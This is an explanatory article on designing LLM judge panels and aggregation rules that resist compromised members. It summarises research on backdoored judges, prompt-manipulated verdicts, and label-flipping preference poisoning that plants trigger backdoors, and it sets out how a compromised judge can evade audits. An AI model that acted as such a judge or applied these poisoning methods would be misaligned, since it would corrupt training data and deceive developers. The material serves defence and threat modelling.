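# Robust aggregation rules for AI judge panels with compromised members

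## What an AI judge panel does and what a compromised member is

An AI judge panel is a group of language models, called judges, that each assess the same text, together with an aggregation rule that combines their verdicts into one. The simplest aggregation rule is majority vote. The text is usually another language model's output, such as an answer to a question, a summary, or a piece of code. AI developers use judges to compare models, and they also use the verdicts as training data. A judge's verdicts can therefore affect how a later model behaves, which gives an outsider a reason to tamper with the judge.

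### From prompt to verdict

A judge is an ordinary language model with some software around it. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) defines a judge as a model, a rubric and a parser. The rubric states in plain language what to assess, what scale to use and what format to reply in. Software pastes the rubric and the item into a prompt, and the model writes a response. The parser, a small program, then extracts a label or a number from the response, and only that label or number reaches the panel.

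Judges work from ordinary written instructions. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) gave their judges a question, an answer and a reference answer, and told them to ignore differences in date format and missing middle names. Each judge had to reply with just "True" if the answer was correct and "False" if it was not. Rubrics can be much longer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints one with ten criteria for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Five of the criteria are hard rules, such as listing exactly five artefacts and choosing each from a different culture and period, and five are looser principles about clarity and style.

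When a judge model refuses to answer or produces malformed output, the parser still has to return a score. In the experiments of Acharya and colleagues it returned zero, which is indistinguishable from a harsh verdict. Across 13 judges, these failures occurred on 0.6% of items in one benchmark and 3.4% in another, and the smallest judge failed this way on 33% of the second benchmark's multilingual prompts.

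A judge can return a label, a score or a ranking. If it is judging summaries of a news article, it can label a summary's accuracy "yes" or "no", or label the better of two summaries "first" or "second". It can also give a summary a score, such as 7 out of 10, or rank three summaries, such as second, third, first.

When judges compare candidates in pairs, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed this out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the study that established the use of LLMs as judges. Scores avoid that problem, but they may miss small differences in quality and tend to drift when the developer changes the judge model. The format also limits which aggregation rules can be used, since one can average scores but not the words "yes" and "no".

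### From verdicts to a trained model

Verdicts become training data mainly through reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. RLAIF is a variant in which a language model compares the answers. Lambert traces the term to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic in which a model compared pairs of answers using a short list of written principles.

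*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline. The judge model receives a prompt and two candidate answers, and the developer records the probabilities it assigns to replying "1" and "2". Lee and colleagues did this twice per pair, once with the answers in each order, and averaged the results to get a soft label, such as 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second.

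The labels then train a reward model, a second network that assigns a number r to any answer. Training pushes the quantity

e^(r1) / (e^(r1) + e^(r2))

towards the judge's 0.6, and it gets there when r1 exceeds r2 by about 0.41. Finally, the model that the developer wants to improve writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

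At the labelling step, a panel combines its members' votes into one label, which replaces the single judge's label. Later stages receive only this label, not the individual votes, and treat it as the truth about which answer is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, describes the change from RLHF to AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers an answer with the probability that an AI does. Any difference between the two probabilities can carry through into the trained model.

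In a summarisation experiment by Lee and colleagues, human raters preferred the output of a model trained with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to that of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time. They preferred a model trained on human preferences to the same baseline 73% of the time, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

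Developers also use shorter routes such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) had a judge label 382 pairs of answers twice, kept the 307 pairs on which both passes agreed, and used 240 of those directly in DPO as "chosen" and "rejected" answers.

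Another route uses the judge's score as the reward during training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the model being trained wrote eight answers to each query, and the judge's scores determined which ones the algorithm reinforced. Both routes remove a stage at which a developer might notice problems with the labels.

### From one judge to several

A single judge's faults affect every label. Zheng and colleagues had already found that judges were sensitive to the order of the answers and could prefer padded answers to concise ones. They also suspected, but could not establish, that judges favoured their own output. Large models were also expensive. In 2024, Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere proposed replacing the one large judge with a "Panel of LLM evaluators" made up of smaller models from different developers.

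Their panel had three members: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared it with GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, on six datasets covering question answering and open-ended chat. For question answering, where each verdict was "correct" or "incorrect", the label with the most votes won. For chat, where the judges gave scores from 1 to 5, the panel reported the average, because often no score had a clear majority.

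Cohen's kappa measured agreement with human annotators on question answering, corrected for chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level). On three datasets of simple factual questions, the panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, against 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. On the chat benchmark, the panel's ranking of models correlated with the public's votes at 0.917, and GPT-4's at 0.817. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the public ranked it fourth. At the prices of the time, the three small models together cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4.

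These results slightly overstate the panel's advantage. When Verga and colleagues rewrote the prompt to tell GPT-4 not to overthink the task, its kappa on the first dataset rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed most of the gap. Haiku alone beat the panel on the third dataset. The study still supports the claims that a few cheap models can match or beat one expensive model, and that using models from different developers dilutes any one model's bias toward its own output.

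Single judges are still common in public leaderboards and companies' internal evaluations, according to *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026). But using several models is also established practice in producing training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, used at least nine language models from five companies to annotate preferences in its early stages alone.

Verga and colleagues wanted to dilute bias and save money, and they did not examine what happens when a panel member fails badly or is controlled by someone else. A panel can offer some protection. An attacker who controls a lone judge controls every label, but controlling one judge in seven gives the attacker only as much influence as the aggregation rule allows.

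### Three causes of a wrong vote

Suppose a panel of seven judges gives yes/no labels and decides by majority, and no attacker controls any of them. Each judge is right on 80% of items, and their errors are independent, so one judge being wrong on an item doesn't change the chance that the others are wrong on it. The majority is wrong only when at least four judges are wrong on the same item. That happens 3.3% of the time, so the panel is right on 96.7% of items.

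The 80% figure is realistic. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions with human preference labels. Excluding ties, the judges matched the human label 79% to 85% of the time. On JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers, the range was much wider, from 65% to 96%. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because real judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

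When one of the seven casts a wrong vote, we cannot tell why from the vote alone. The cause may be chance. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same judge can give different verdicts on the same input. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI models 29 comparisons 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so this was a stress test. Yagubyan also shuffled their order between runs, so sensitivity to order may account for some of the differences. A simple remedy for this kind of random error is to ask again and take the majority verdict. In this experiment, a majority over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average.

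Systematic bias is an error in a consistent direction, so repeating the judgment does not reduce it. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that scored above 0.95 for self-consistency but strongly favoured one position in the prompt. Qwen chose the answer in the favoured position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of models judged every pair of answers in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts switched to the other answer when the order was reversed. Chance cannot explain a rate that high without order bias, because if a judge picks a given answer with probability q regardless of order, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds one half. Each family also gave answers from its own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage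 points more support than the other judges did. Changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and a lot of bias. If that is right, adding judges helps less than one would expect from the 96.7% figure. A vote among seven judges averages out chance errors, but it averages out biases only to the extent that they differ between judges, so if all seven favour long answers, the panel will too.

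The remaining cause is control by an attacker. A compromised judge is one whose verdict an attacker controls on at least some items, and any other judge is called honest. An honest judge can still be biased or wrong on most items. An attacker can gain control in different ways. The model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular feature of an item triggers, or the text under assessment may contain instructions that the judge follows. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of the security literature by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), lists attacks that use such instructions to make a judge select whichever answer the attacker has chosen.

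A judge's bias can let someone else control its verdicts. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each list with reworded copies of its own entries. Two of the three judges they tested, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time. Nobody had tampered with either judge, but both were biased towards length. Anyone who knew this and could edit the answers could dictate most of the verdicts, so against that person the two judges were effectively compromised. Newer judges seem less vulnerable to this trick. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of them.

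A controlled judge differs from a merely unreliable one because the attacker chooses which items it gets wrong. Suppose an attacker controls one of the seven judges and makes it vote wrongly on 20 chosen items out of 1,000, while it works normally on the other 980. Its expected accuracy falls from 80% to 78.4%, but sampling noise alone typically moves an honest judge's score on 1,000 items by about 1.3 points in either direction. Even an auditor who had the correct answer to every item would have little reason to single this judge out. The judge would cast the same 20 wrong votes if it were asked again or if the order of the answers were swapped.

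## Specifying the attack the panel must withstand

No aggregation rule is safe against every attacker, because an attacker who controls all seven judges decides every label. Before comparing rules, a panel's designer therefore has to write down what the attacker can do (which security engineers call a threat model) and how much damage is acceptable.

### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

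The number of compromised judges matters most, because an aggregation rule's guarantee holds only up to a certain limit. How many judges an attacker can compromise depends on the method of attack. A backdoor in one downloaded model compromises one judge, but every judge reads the text being assessed, so manipulative text can sway several at once.

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who write the text being judged. Such an attacker can put anything into its own answer but cannot change the judge's prompt or weights, or see the rival answer. Digital signatures and encryption don't help, because the manipulative passage is a genuine part of the submission. Li and colleagues tried 15 attacks and found no family of judge models that consistently resisted them. A designer worried about such attacks should count every judge the text could sway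 as compromised, and that may be most of the panel.

The attacker's knowledge also matters. Li and colleagues distinguish attackers who rely on general tricks or feedback from those who have the judge's prompt and scoring rules and can optimise their text against that information. In the researchers' tests on a commercial judge run by Alibaba Cloud, standard attacks had little effect, but optimised text with a long suffix raised the scores substantially.

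On a panel, the attacker may also know the aggregation rule and the other judges' verdicts. Suppose one of our seven judges is compromised, honest judges are right on 80% of items, and the panel decides by majority. The compromised vote changes the outcome only when the six honest judges split three against three, which happens on 8.2% of items. An attacker who can't see the other verdicts has to vote wrongly on every item it hopes to corrupt. If it sees them first, it can vote wrongly only on the evenly split items and still cause as many panel errors as if it always voted wrongly. The compromised judge would then be right on 91.8% of items, so a rule that gives more weight to judges with good records would give it more weight than an honest judge.

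The designer also has to decide whether the attacker can choose which items its judge gets wrong, either by using a trigger or by writing the items. If the attacker cannot, the compromised judge is much like a weak honest one, and voting works well despite such a judge's errors.

Finally, attackers have different goals. One may want to flip particular labels, for instance to get an unsafe answer approved. Another may want to introduce a general bias, such as a preference for one company's products, and can do so by changing the outcome of a small share of close calls. A third may only want to stall the pipeline. Precautions against flipped labels can make stalling easier. If the developer accepts a label only when all seven judges agree, a single compromised judge can block every item by dissenting.

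### How a backdoored judge behaves on ordinary items

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) built and tested backdoored judges in *BadJudge*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open-weight model, on 100,000 examples from Feedback-Collection, a dataset of answers with scores from 1 to 5. They poisoned some of the examples so that the judge would associate a trigger with the top score. They then trained a second model to include the trigger in every answer, and had the judge score that model's answers to 80 MT-Bench questions.

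The experiment compared three levels of access to the judge's training data. With minimal access, the attacker can only supply text, for instance by posting it on websites that someone may later scrape. With partial access, the attacker also sets the labels, as a malicious annotator could. With full access, the attacker also chooses which examples to poison, like someone who publishes a ready-made judge for others to download. The table gives Tong and colleagues' results for a rare-word trigger in 10% of the training data. The last column shows how often the judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini on answers without the trigger. Before poisoning, it agreed 42.5% of the time.

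| Attacker's access | Mean score before | Mean score after | Answers given the top score after | Agreement on clean answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% | 55.0% |
| Partial | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% | 46.2% |
| Full | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% | 45.0% |

The answers did not deserve these scores, since GPT-4o-mini gave them about 1.6 on average. With full access, poisoning 1% of the data raised the mean score from 1.4 to 4.6, and 81.2% of answers got the top score.

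The last column would not alarm an auditor, because agreement rose slightly in all three cases, and with 80 questions, sampling noise alone typically moves such a figure by about 5.5 points. The same study provides cleaner evidence from a yes/no judge, a safety filter that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the filter's training data. Its rate of passing unsafe prompts under attack rose from 45% to 83%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts went from 92.72% to 92.74%.

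Other backdoors in the study were easier to spot because they also changed the judge's ordinary behaviour. When the attacker had partial access, a trigger based on writing style cut agreement on clean answers from 42.5% to 23.8%. When the attacker had full access, a judge that compared answers in pairs chose the attacker's answer 95% of the time, but its accuracy on clean pairs fell from 78.75% to 53.8%. The specification should still assume a competent attacker, who can build a backdoor that leaves ordinary behaviour intact.

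The best defence that Tong and colleagues found was model merging, which means averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base. They merged a judge trained to give scores with one trained to compare pairs. Both were poisoned, yet the merged judge gave the attacker's answers a mean score of 1.62 instead of 4.90, and never the top score. Merging did not help against the weaker minimal-access backdoor, where the mean went from 2.33 to 2.38. It also requires the weights of both models, so a developer cannot use it on a judge available only through another company's interface.

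### How many wrong labels change the trained model

To decide how much damage is acceptable, the designer needs to know what wrong labels do to the model trained on them. The percentages below refer to labels that reach training, so they correspond to the panel's errors, not one judge's.

*GREAT* (2025) summarizes early studies from 2023 and 2024 that steered models with as little as 1–5% poisoned preference data. In one of them, described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), Rando and Tramèr planted a trigger that let any prompt containing it bypass the model's safety training.

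Rando and Tramèr's attacker could tamper with the text of the comparisons as well as the labels. A compromised judge is more like the attacker in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025), an annotator who can only set labels. Kusaka and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favour long answers, then trained models with DPO. Depending on the model and dataset, the outputs were 25% to 163% longer than those of a model trained on the original labels.

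They also showed that an attacker can often get a similar effect with fewer flips. If a reward model computes its score from n features of an answer and the dataset has far more than n comparisons, the dataset is redundant. Many different sets of flips then produce the same reward model, and the attacker can look for the smallest. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, this reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30%, but it also weakened the attack, making one model's outputs 27% longer instead of 55%. On a small dataset with fewer training comparisons than features, it did not reduce the number of flips. A large dataset therefore gives less protection than one might expect from its number of labels.

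Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied the whole training pipeline. They added a trigger phrase to some harmful prompts in a preference dataset and swapped the preferred and rejected answers for those prompts. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with DPO, flipping 2% of the pairs made it comply with every harmful test prompt that contained the trigger. Training through a reward model and reinforcement learning was much harder to attack, and flipping 5% of the pairs had no meaningful effect.

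That resistance disappeared when the attacker had also poisoned supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the refusal examples at that stage. Clean preference training seemed to erase the backdoor, but training on 5% flipped pairs made it reappear. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples, or about 22 of 4,500, reduced the share of flipped pairs needed from 2% to 1% or less. The damage a panel's errors can do therefore depends on data the panel never sees. However, a compromised judge cannot insert a trigger phrase into prompts, so the attacker must also supply some prompts or choose a phrase that already occurs in them.

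A model can also learn a poisoned preference without fully acting on it. In an experiment from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO pairs favoured answers that were negative about AI. Two models learned to prefer the poisoned answer in nearly all of those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

### Why the choice of items matters

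In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) mathematically analyzed flipped labels for a simplified model whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of an answer's features. During DPO, each comparison pushes the weights, and training settles where the pushes cancel out. Flipping a label changes that comparison's push by the same vector whatever the current weights are.

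Suppose the attacker wants training to settle at weights of its own choosing. Let g be the total push that the clean data would exert there. The attacker then needs a set of flips whose combined effect cancels g. With features scaled to length at most 1, no single flip can contribute more than 2β, where β is a setting of DPO, so the attacker needs at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

flips. Below that number, no choice of items can succeed. Above it, success depends on whether the attacker can find comparisons whose effects point the right way. Random flips point in many directions and largely cancel each other.

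Yang, Xu and Lai measured the difference in an October 2026 follow-up, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They trained the simplified model on 160,000 comparisons, flipped 30% of the labels in three different ways, and measured how far the resulting model's choices diverged from those of a model trained on clean labels, where 0 means no difference. Random flips gave 0.041, and flips of the comparisons with the largest individual effects gave 0.155. Flips aimed at a target model gave 0.289, about seven times the divergence from the same number of random flips.

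One standard correction assumes that labels flip at random at a known rate. When flips were random, it reduced the divergence to 0.010, but under the targeted attack it raised the divergence to 1.079, nearly four times the figure with no defence.

Flipping 30% of labels is a severe stress test, and the model was far simpler than a language model. Smaller runs used 6,000 comparisons from the same source, with targeted flips of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. The divergence, measured on a different scale, was 0.015, 0.035, 0.076 and 0.110 respectively. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of flips, with no sign of a threshold below which flips were harmless.

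Overall accuracy is therefore the wrong thing to specify for a panel. Suppose a panel labels 100,000 comparisons and gets 99% of them right. If its 1,000 errors fall at random, it gets about 10 wrong among 1,000 comparisons of one company's products, and the model still learns the right preference. If an attacker has arranged for all 1,000 errors to fall on those comparisons, the panel is still 99% accurate, but the model learns the reverse of the truth about that company. An auditor who checks 500 random labels will find about five errors in either case, so the error rate alone would not reveal the attack. A careful auditor might notice that all five errors in the second case concern the same company.

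With no attacker, the seven-judge panel is wrong on 3.3% of items, more than the 2% of flipped pairs that sufficed for Sanderson and colleagues. The panel's errors may make the trained model somewhat worse, but they cannot teach it to respond to a trigger because they have no connection to one.

### A specification for the seven-judge panel

Suppose the developer downloaded two of the seven judges from a public repository and reaches the other five through their makers' interfaces. The labels will go straight into DPO. The developer considers the two downloaded models the likeliest way in, and expects any backdoor in them to be well made. A reasonable specification would then be:

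| Question | Answer for this panel |
|---|---|
| How many judges does the attacker control? | Up to two of the seven |
| What does it know? | The aggregation rule, but not the other judges' verdicts on an item, because each judge votes separately |
| Does it pick the items? | Yes, through a trigger that occurs in up to 2% of them |
| How do its judges behave on other items? | Like honest judges, right 80% of the time |
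| What does it want? | To flip the panel's label on the items with the trigger |
| What must the panel achieve? | The right label on at least 90% of items with the trigger, and on at least 95% of the rest |

The 90% standard is based on evidence about how many wrong labels an attack needs. If 2% of items carry the trigger and the panel gets at most a tenth of those wrong, the attack mislabels at most 0.2% of the training data. That is a tenth of what Sanderson and colleagues needed with DPO alone, and the other nine-tenths of the labels on those items would still train the model toward the right preference. Their threshold comes from one small model and one dataset, so a developer with more at stake should measure its own threshold by deliberately flipping some labels and training on them.

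## How many corrupted judges a majority vote can absorb

To change a majority verdict, an attacker needs enough votes to outnumber the honest judges that are right. The number needed depends on how often honest judges are right, but the best-known bound assumes that they always are.

### The textbook bound

Suppose a panel has n judges, f of them are compromised, and every honest judge gives the right label. The right label gets at least n − f votes and the wrong one at most f, so the right label wins whenever n − f > f. The smallest panel that survives f corrupted votes therefore has

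n = 2f + 1

judges. Three judges absorb one corrupted vote, five absorb two, and seven absorb three. Acharya and colleagues give the same condition, fewer than half the voters corrupted, as the standard threshold for yes/no votes. A stricter limit of one third applies when the members have to reach agreement by messaging one another, but Chen, Kar and Moura (2018) explain in *The Internet of Things* that a central program collecting all the votes needs only an uncompromised majority.

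Majority voting cannot help once attackers hold more than half the votes. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, ran teams of two honest and three adversarial language models. They point out that an honest minority must either carry extra weight or be more capable than the attackers.

### When honest judges make mistakes

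*Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on a blockchain with panels of jurors, distinguishes a juror's honesty from its competence, meaning the probability that an honest juror is right. The 2f + 1 bound is based on the number of honest judges and assumes they are competent.

In our panel of seven, honest judges are right 80% of the time. Assume that the compromised judges always vote for the wrong label on the items the attacker targets. The right label still needs four votes, and only honest judges can supply them. With two compromised judges, at least four of the remaining five must be right. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41.0%, and all five with probability 0.8⁵ = 32.8%, so the panel is right 73.7% of the time. For any odd n and any honest accuracy p, the panel's accuracy is the sum of

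C(n − f, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − f − k)

over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n − f, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b judges from a.

| Compromised judges | Honest judges | Honest judges that must be right | Panel is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4 | 96.7% |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 90.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 73.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 41.0% |

A panel of seven judges with three corrupted members is less accurate than a coin flip, even though the textbook bound allows three. For the majority to be right, all four honest judges have to be right on the same item. With two corrupted members, the panel is still less accurate than one honest judge working alone.

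A panel's tolerance is the largest number of compromised judges with which it still meets a given standard, so it depends on the standard. Majority vote among these seven judges has a tolerance of two if the panel only has to beat a coin flip, and one if it has to beat a single honest judge. The specification in the previous section requires the right label on 90% of items with the trigger while two judges are compromised, and the panel falls far short of that. With one compromised judge, it exceeds 90% by a tenth of a percentage point, so its tolerance at that standard is one.

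The failure would be hard to notice. If the trigger occurs in 2% of items, two compromised judges lower the panel's overall accuracy from 96.7% to 96.2%. But the panel mislabels 26% of the items with the trigger, which is about 0.5% of the training data, above the specified limit of 0.2%.

The developer could meet the standard by adding four honest judges, since a panel with nine honest judges out of eleven would give the right label 91.4% of the time. It could also keep the panel at seven and find more accurate honest judges, but each of the five would need to be right about 89% of the time for the panel to reach 90%. Or it could require more than a bare majority, which would leave some items without a label.

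### What a larger panel can and cannot fix

The case for adding judges rests on a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. An odd number of voters choose between two options, one of them correct. If their errors are independent and every voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

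To see why it rises, add two judges to a panel of 2m + 1. They turn a wrong verdict into a right one only if the panel was one vote short and both are right. They do the reverse only if the panel was right by a single vote and both are wrong. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives a net gain of

C(2m + 1, m) × (p(1 − p))^(m + 1) × (2p − 1)

which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Going from five judges to seven at 80% accuracy adds 2.5 percentage points, from 94.2% to 96.7%.

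The condition of equal accuracy matters in practice because the next judge a developer can find may be less accurate than its current ones. Adding two judges improves our honest panel of seven only if each is right more than two thirds of the time. Two judges with 60% accuracy would lower the panel's accuracy from 96.7% to 95.9%, even though each is more accurate than chance. Independence is the condition that real panels violate most severely. Kohli found that nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy on a task where independent voting should have given about 94%.

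A compromised judge breaks the equal-accuracy condition, since its accuracy on the targeted items is zero. Fortunately, part of the theorem survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a majority vote still approaches certainty as the group grows if the voters are better than chance on average. In our case the average is (1 − f/n) × p. Requiring it to exceed one half gives

f/n < 1 − 1/(2p)

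which is the largest share of compromised judges that a large panel can absorb. It reaches the textbook figure of one half only when p = 1.

| Accuracy of honest judges | Limit for a large panel | Seven judges, one compromised | Seven judges, two compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16.7% | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| 70% | 28.6% | 74.4% | 52.8% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 90.1% | 73.7% |
| 90% | 44.4% | 98.4% | 91.9% |

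The last two columns show how often a panel of seven is right. At 80% accuracy, the limit falls between two compromised judges out of seven (28.6%) and three (42.9%). If the panel triples in size and the compromised share stays at two out of seven (6 out of 21), the panel's accuracy rises from 73.7% to 83.6%. If the share stays at three out of seven (9 out of 21), accuracy falls from 41.0% to 27.5%. Adding judges therefore helps only if the attacker's share stays below the limit. It may not help a developer who downloads the extra models from the repository that supplied the compromised ones.

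For a small panel, average accuracy does not determine how often the majority is right. With two compromised judges, our seven have an average accuracy of 57.1%, and the panel is right on 73.7% of items. Seven honest judges who were each right 57.1% of the time would together be right on 65.3%. *More, better or different?* (2024), a study of jury theorems, explains this kind of difference by noting that if members are unequal, some must be better than the average, and their influence can outweigh that of the weak ones.

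### Whether the attacker knows the right answer

Engineers who study sensor networks often give a higher limit. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) defines the critical share of attackers as the share that makes the combined decision no better than a coin flip. It puts this share at one half, even though the honest sensors make mistakes.

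The two limits differ because they assume different attackers. In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) assumed that a compromised sensor knows only its own noisy observation. The worst it can do is reverse its own verdict, and sometimes that verdict was wrong, so the reversed vote is right with probability 1 − p. The average accuracy is then

(1 − f/n) × p + (f/n) × (1 − p)

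which stays above one half as long as f/n is below one half, whatever the value of p. If our compromised judges worked this way and were as accurate as the honest ones before reversing, the panel would be right 91.8% of the time with one of them, 81.3% with two and 62.6% with three.

That assumption suits an attacker who wants to cause general damage and has no better way to find the right label than the judge, but not the attacker in our specification, who uses a trigger. Someone who puts a trigger into an unsafe answer already knows that the right label is "unsafe", and the compromised judge only has to recognise the trigger and vote "safe". A designer who expects triggers should therefore use the lower limit.

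### Hard items lower the limit

An accuracy of 80% is an average over items, so honest judges could be right 90% of the time on two thirds of the items and 60% on the rest. With two compromised judges, the panel would then be right on 91.9% of the easy items and 33.7% of the hard ones. Even one compromised judge would lower the panel's accuracy on the hard items to 54.4%. An attacker who can choose the items will choose hard ones, so the p in the formula should be the honest judges' accuracy on the hardest items the attacker could plausibly use.

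The accuracy of uncompromised judges can be low. The nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items in one set of 1,000, a third of which were the items that had most divided human annotators. The task had three possible labels, but if judges made errors at this rate on yes/no items, a majority vote of a large panel could absorb at most 22% to 30% corrupted members. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the items, so an attacker who wanted a wrong label on those would not have needed to compromise any judge.

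When p falls below one half, the limit becomes negative and adding honest judges makes the panel worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a courtroom example of this, in which a juror may be right in most cases but wrong in most of those where a lying witness seems honest. It also gives a version of the jury theorem that allows for such cases. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the evidence favors the correct verdict, plus half the share in which it favors neither. Adding honest judges to a panel therefore cannot make up for items that mislead most of them.

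An attacker can deliberately write text that misleads a judge. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) used text designed to manipulate the verdict of a small judge model, Gemma-3-4B, and succeeded 73.8% of the time. Against a committee of seven different models, the success rate fell to 19.3%. Condorcet's theorem can't explain this improvement, because it requires a judge's probability of being right, p, to exceed one half, and a judge that is fooled most of the time doesn't meet that condition. Maloyan attributes the improvement to the variety of the models.

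Another result in the thesis gives a condition that a designer can check item by item. If more than half of the judges keep the same verdict under every change the attacker can make to the text, the panel's verdict stays the same too. The judges do not need to be generally accurate, and their errors do not need to be independent. However, the result guarantees only that the verdict is stable, so if those judges agree on the wrong label, the panel's verdict will stay wrong.

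### Whether another voting rule would absorb more

Majority vote is a strong choice for yes/no labels from judges of equal quality. *Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2020) considers an attacker who sees all the votes and then changes any k of them. It compares balanced voting rules, under which each label wins in exactly half of all possible combinations of votes. Among these rules, with an odd number of voters, the attacker can overturn the fewest combinations under majority vote. In a panel of seven, changing one vote can overturn only the 4–3 splits, which make up 70 of the 128 combinations. If the panel followed one designated judge instead, changing that judge's vote would overturn all 128.

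An attacker who can choose which vote to change after seeing all seven is more dangerous than one who controls a fixed judge. The fixed judge would sometimes have been wrong anyway, so controlling it gains nothing on those items, whereas an attacker who sees the votes first always changes a correct one. With one vote changed per item, our panel would be right on 85.2% of items, compared with 90.1% if the attacker controlled one fixed judge. With two, it would be right on 57.7%, compared with 73.7%.

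Heilman's proof counts every combination of votes equally and does not consider which label is correct. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority voting makes the fewest errors when the judges are honest, independent and equally accurate and both labels are equally common. If one label is much rarer, a different threshold can do better. Chen and colleagues describe a rule for sensors in which the number of votes needed depends on how common each answer is and how many attackers the system has to withstand.

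### Ties and repeated samples

An eighth judge does not raise the textbook bound. If four of eight judges are corrupted, the vote can end in a 4–4 tie, so eight judges can absorb only three corrupted votes, the same as seven. The eighth judge also does not improve an honest panel that breaks ties with a coin flip. The extra vote turns some narrow wins and some narrow losses into ties. When all the judges are equally accurate, these two effects cancel exactly, and the panel's accuracy stays at 96.7%.

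A fixed tie-breaking rule favours one label. Suppose eight judges label answers "safe" or "unsafe", one judge is compromised, and a tie counts as "unsafe". The attacker needs five "safe" votes to get an unsafe answer approved, and the panel prevents this 96.7% of the time. But a tie is enough to get a safe answer rejected, so the panel labels safe answers correctly only 85.2% of the time. This rule can make sense if approving an unsafe answer is much worse than rejecting a safe one. Otherwise an odd panel is simpler, although it becomes even if one judge refuses to answer and the software drops its vote. An odd panel can also tie when there are three labels, which happened on at most about 1% of items in Kohli's nine-judge panel.

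Enlarging a panel by asking the same judge several times does not produce independent errors. The samples do not influence one another, but they share everything except the random choice of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about secret ballots: voters who never communicate still make the same mistakes if they share misleading evidence or ways of thinking.

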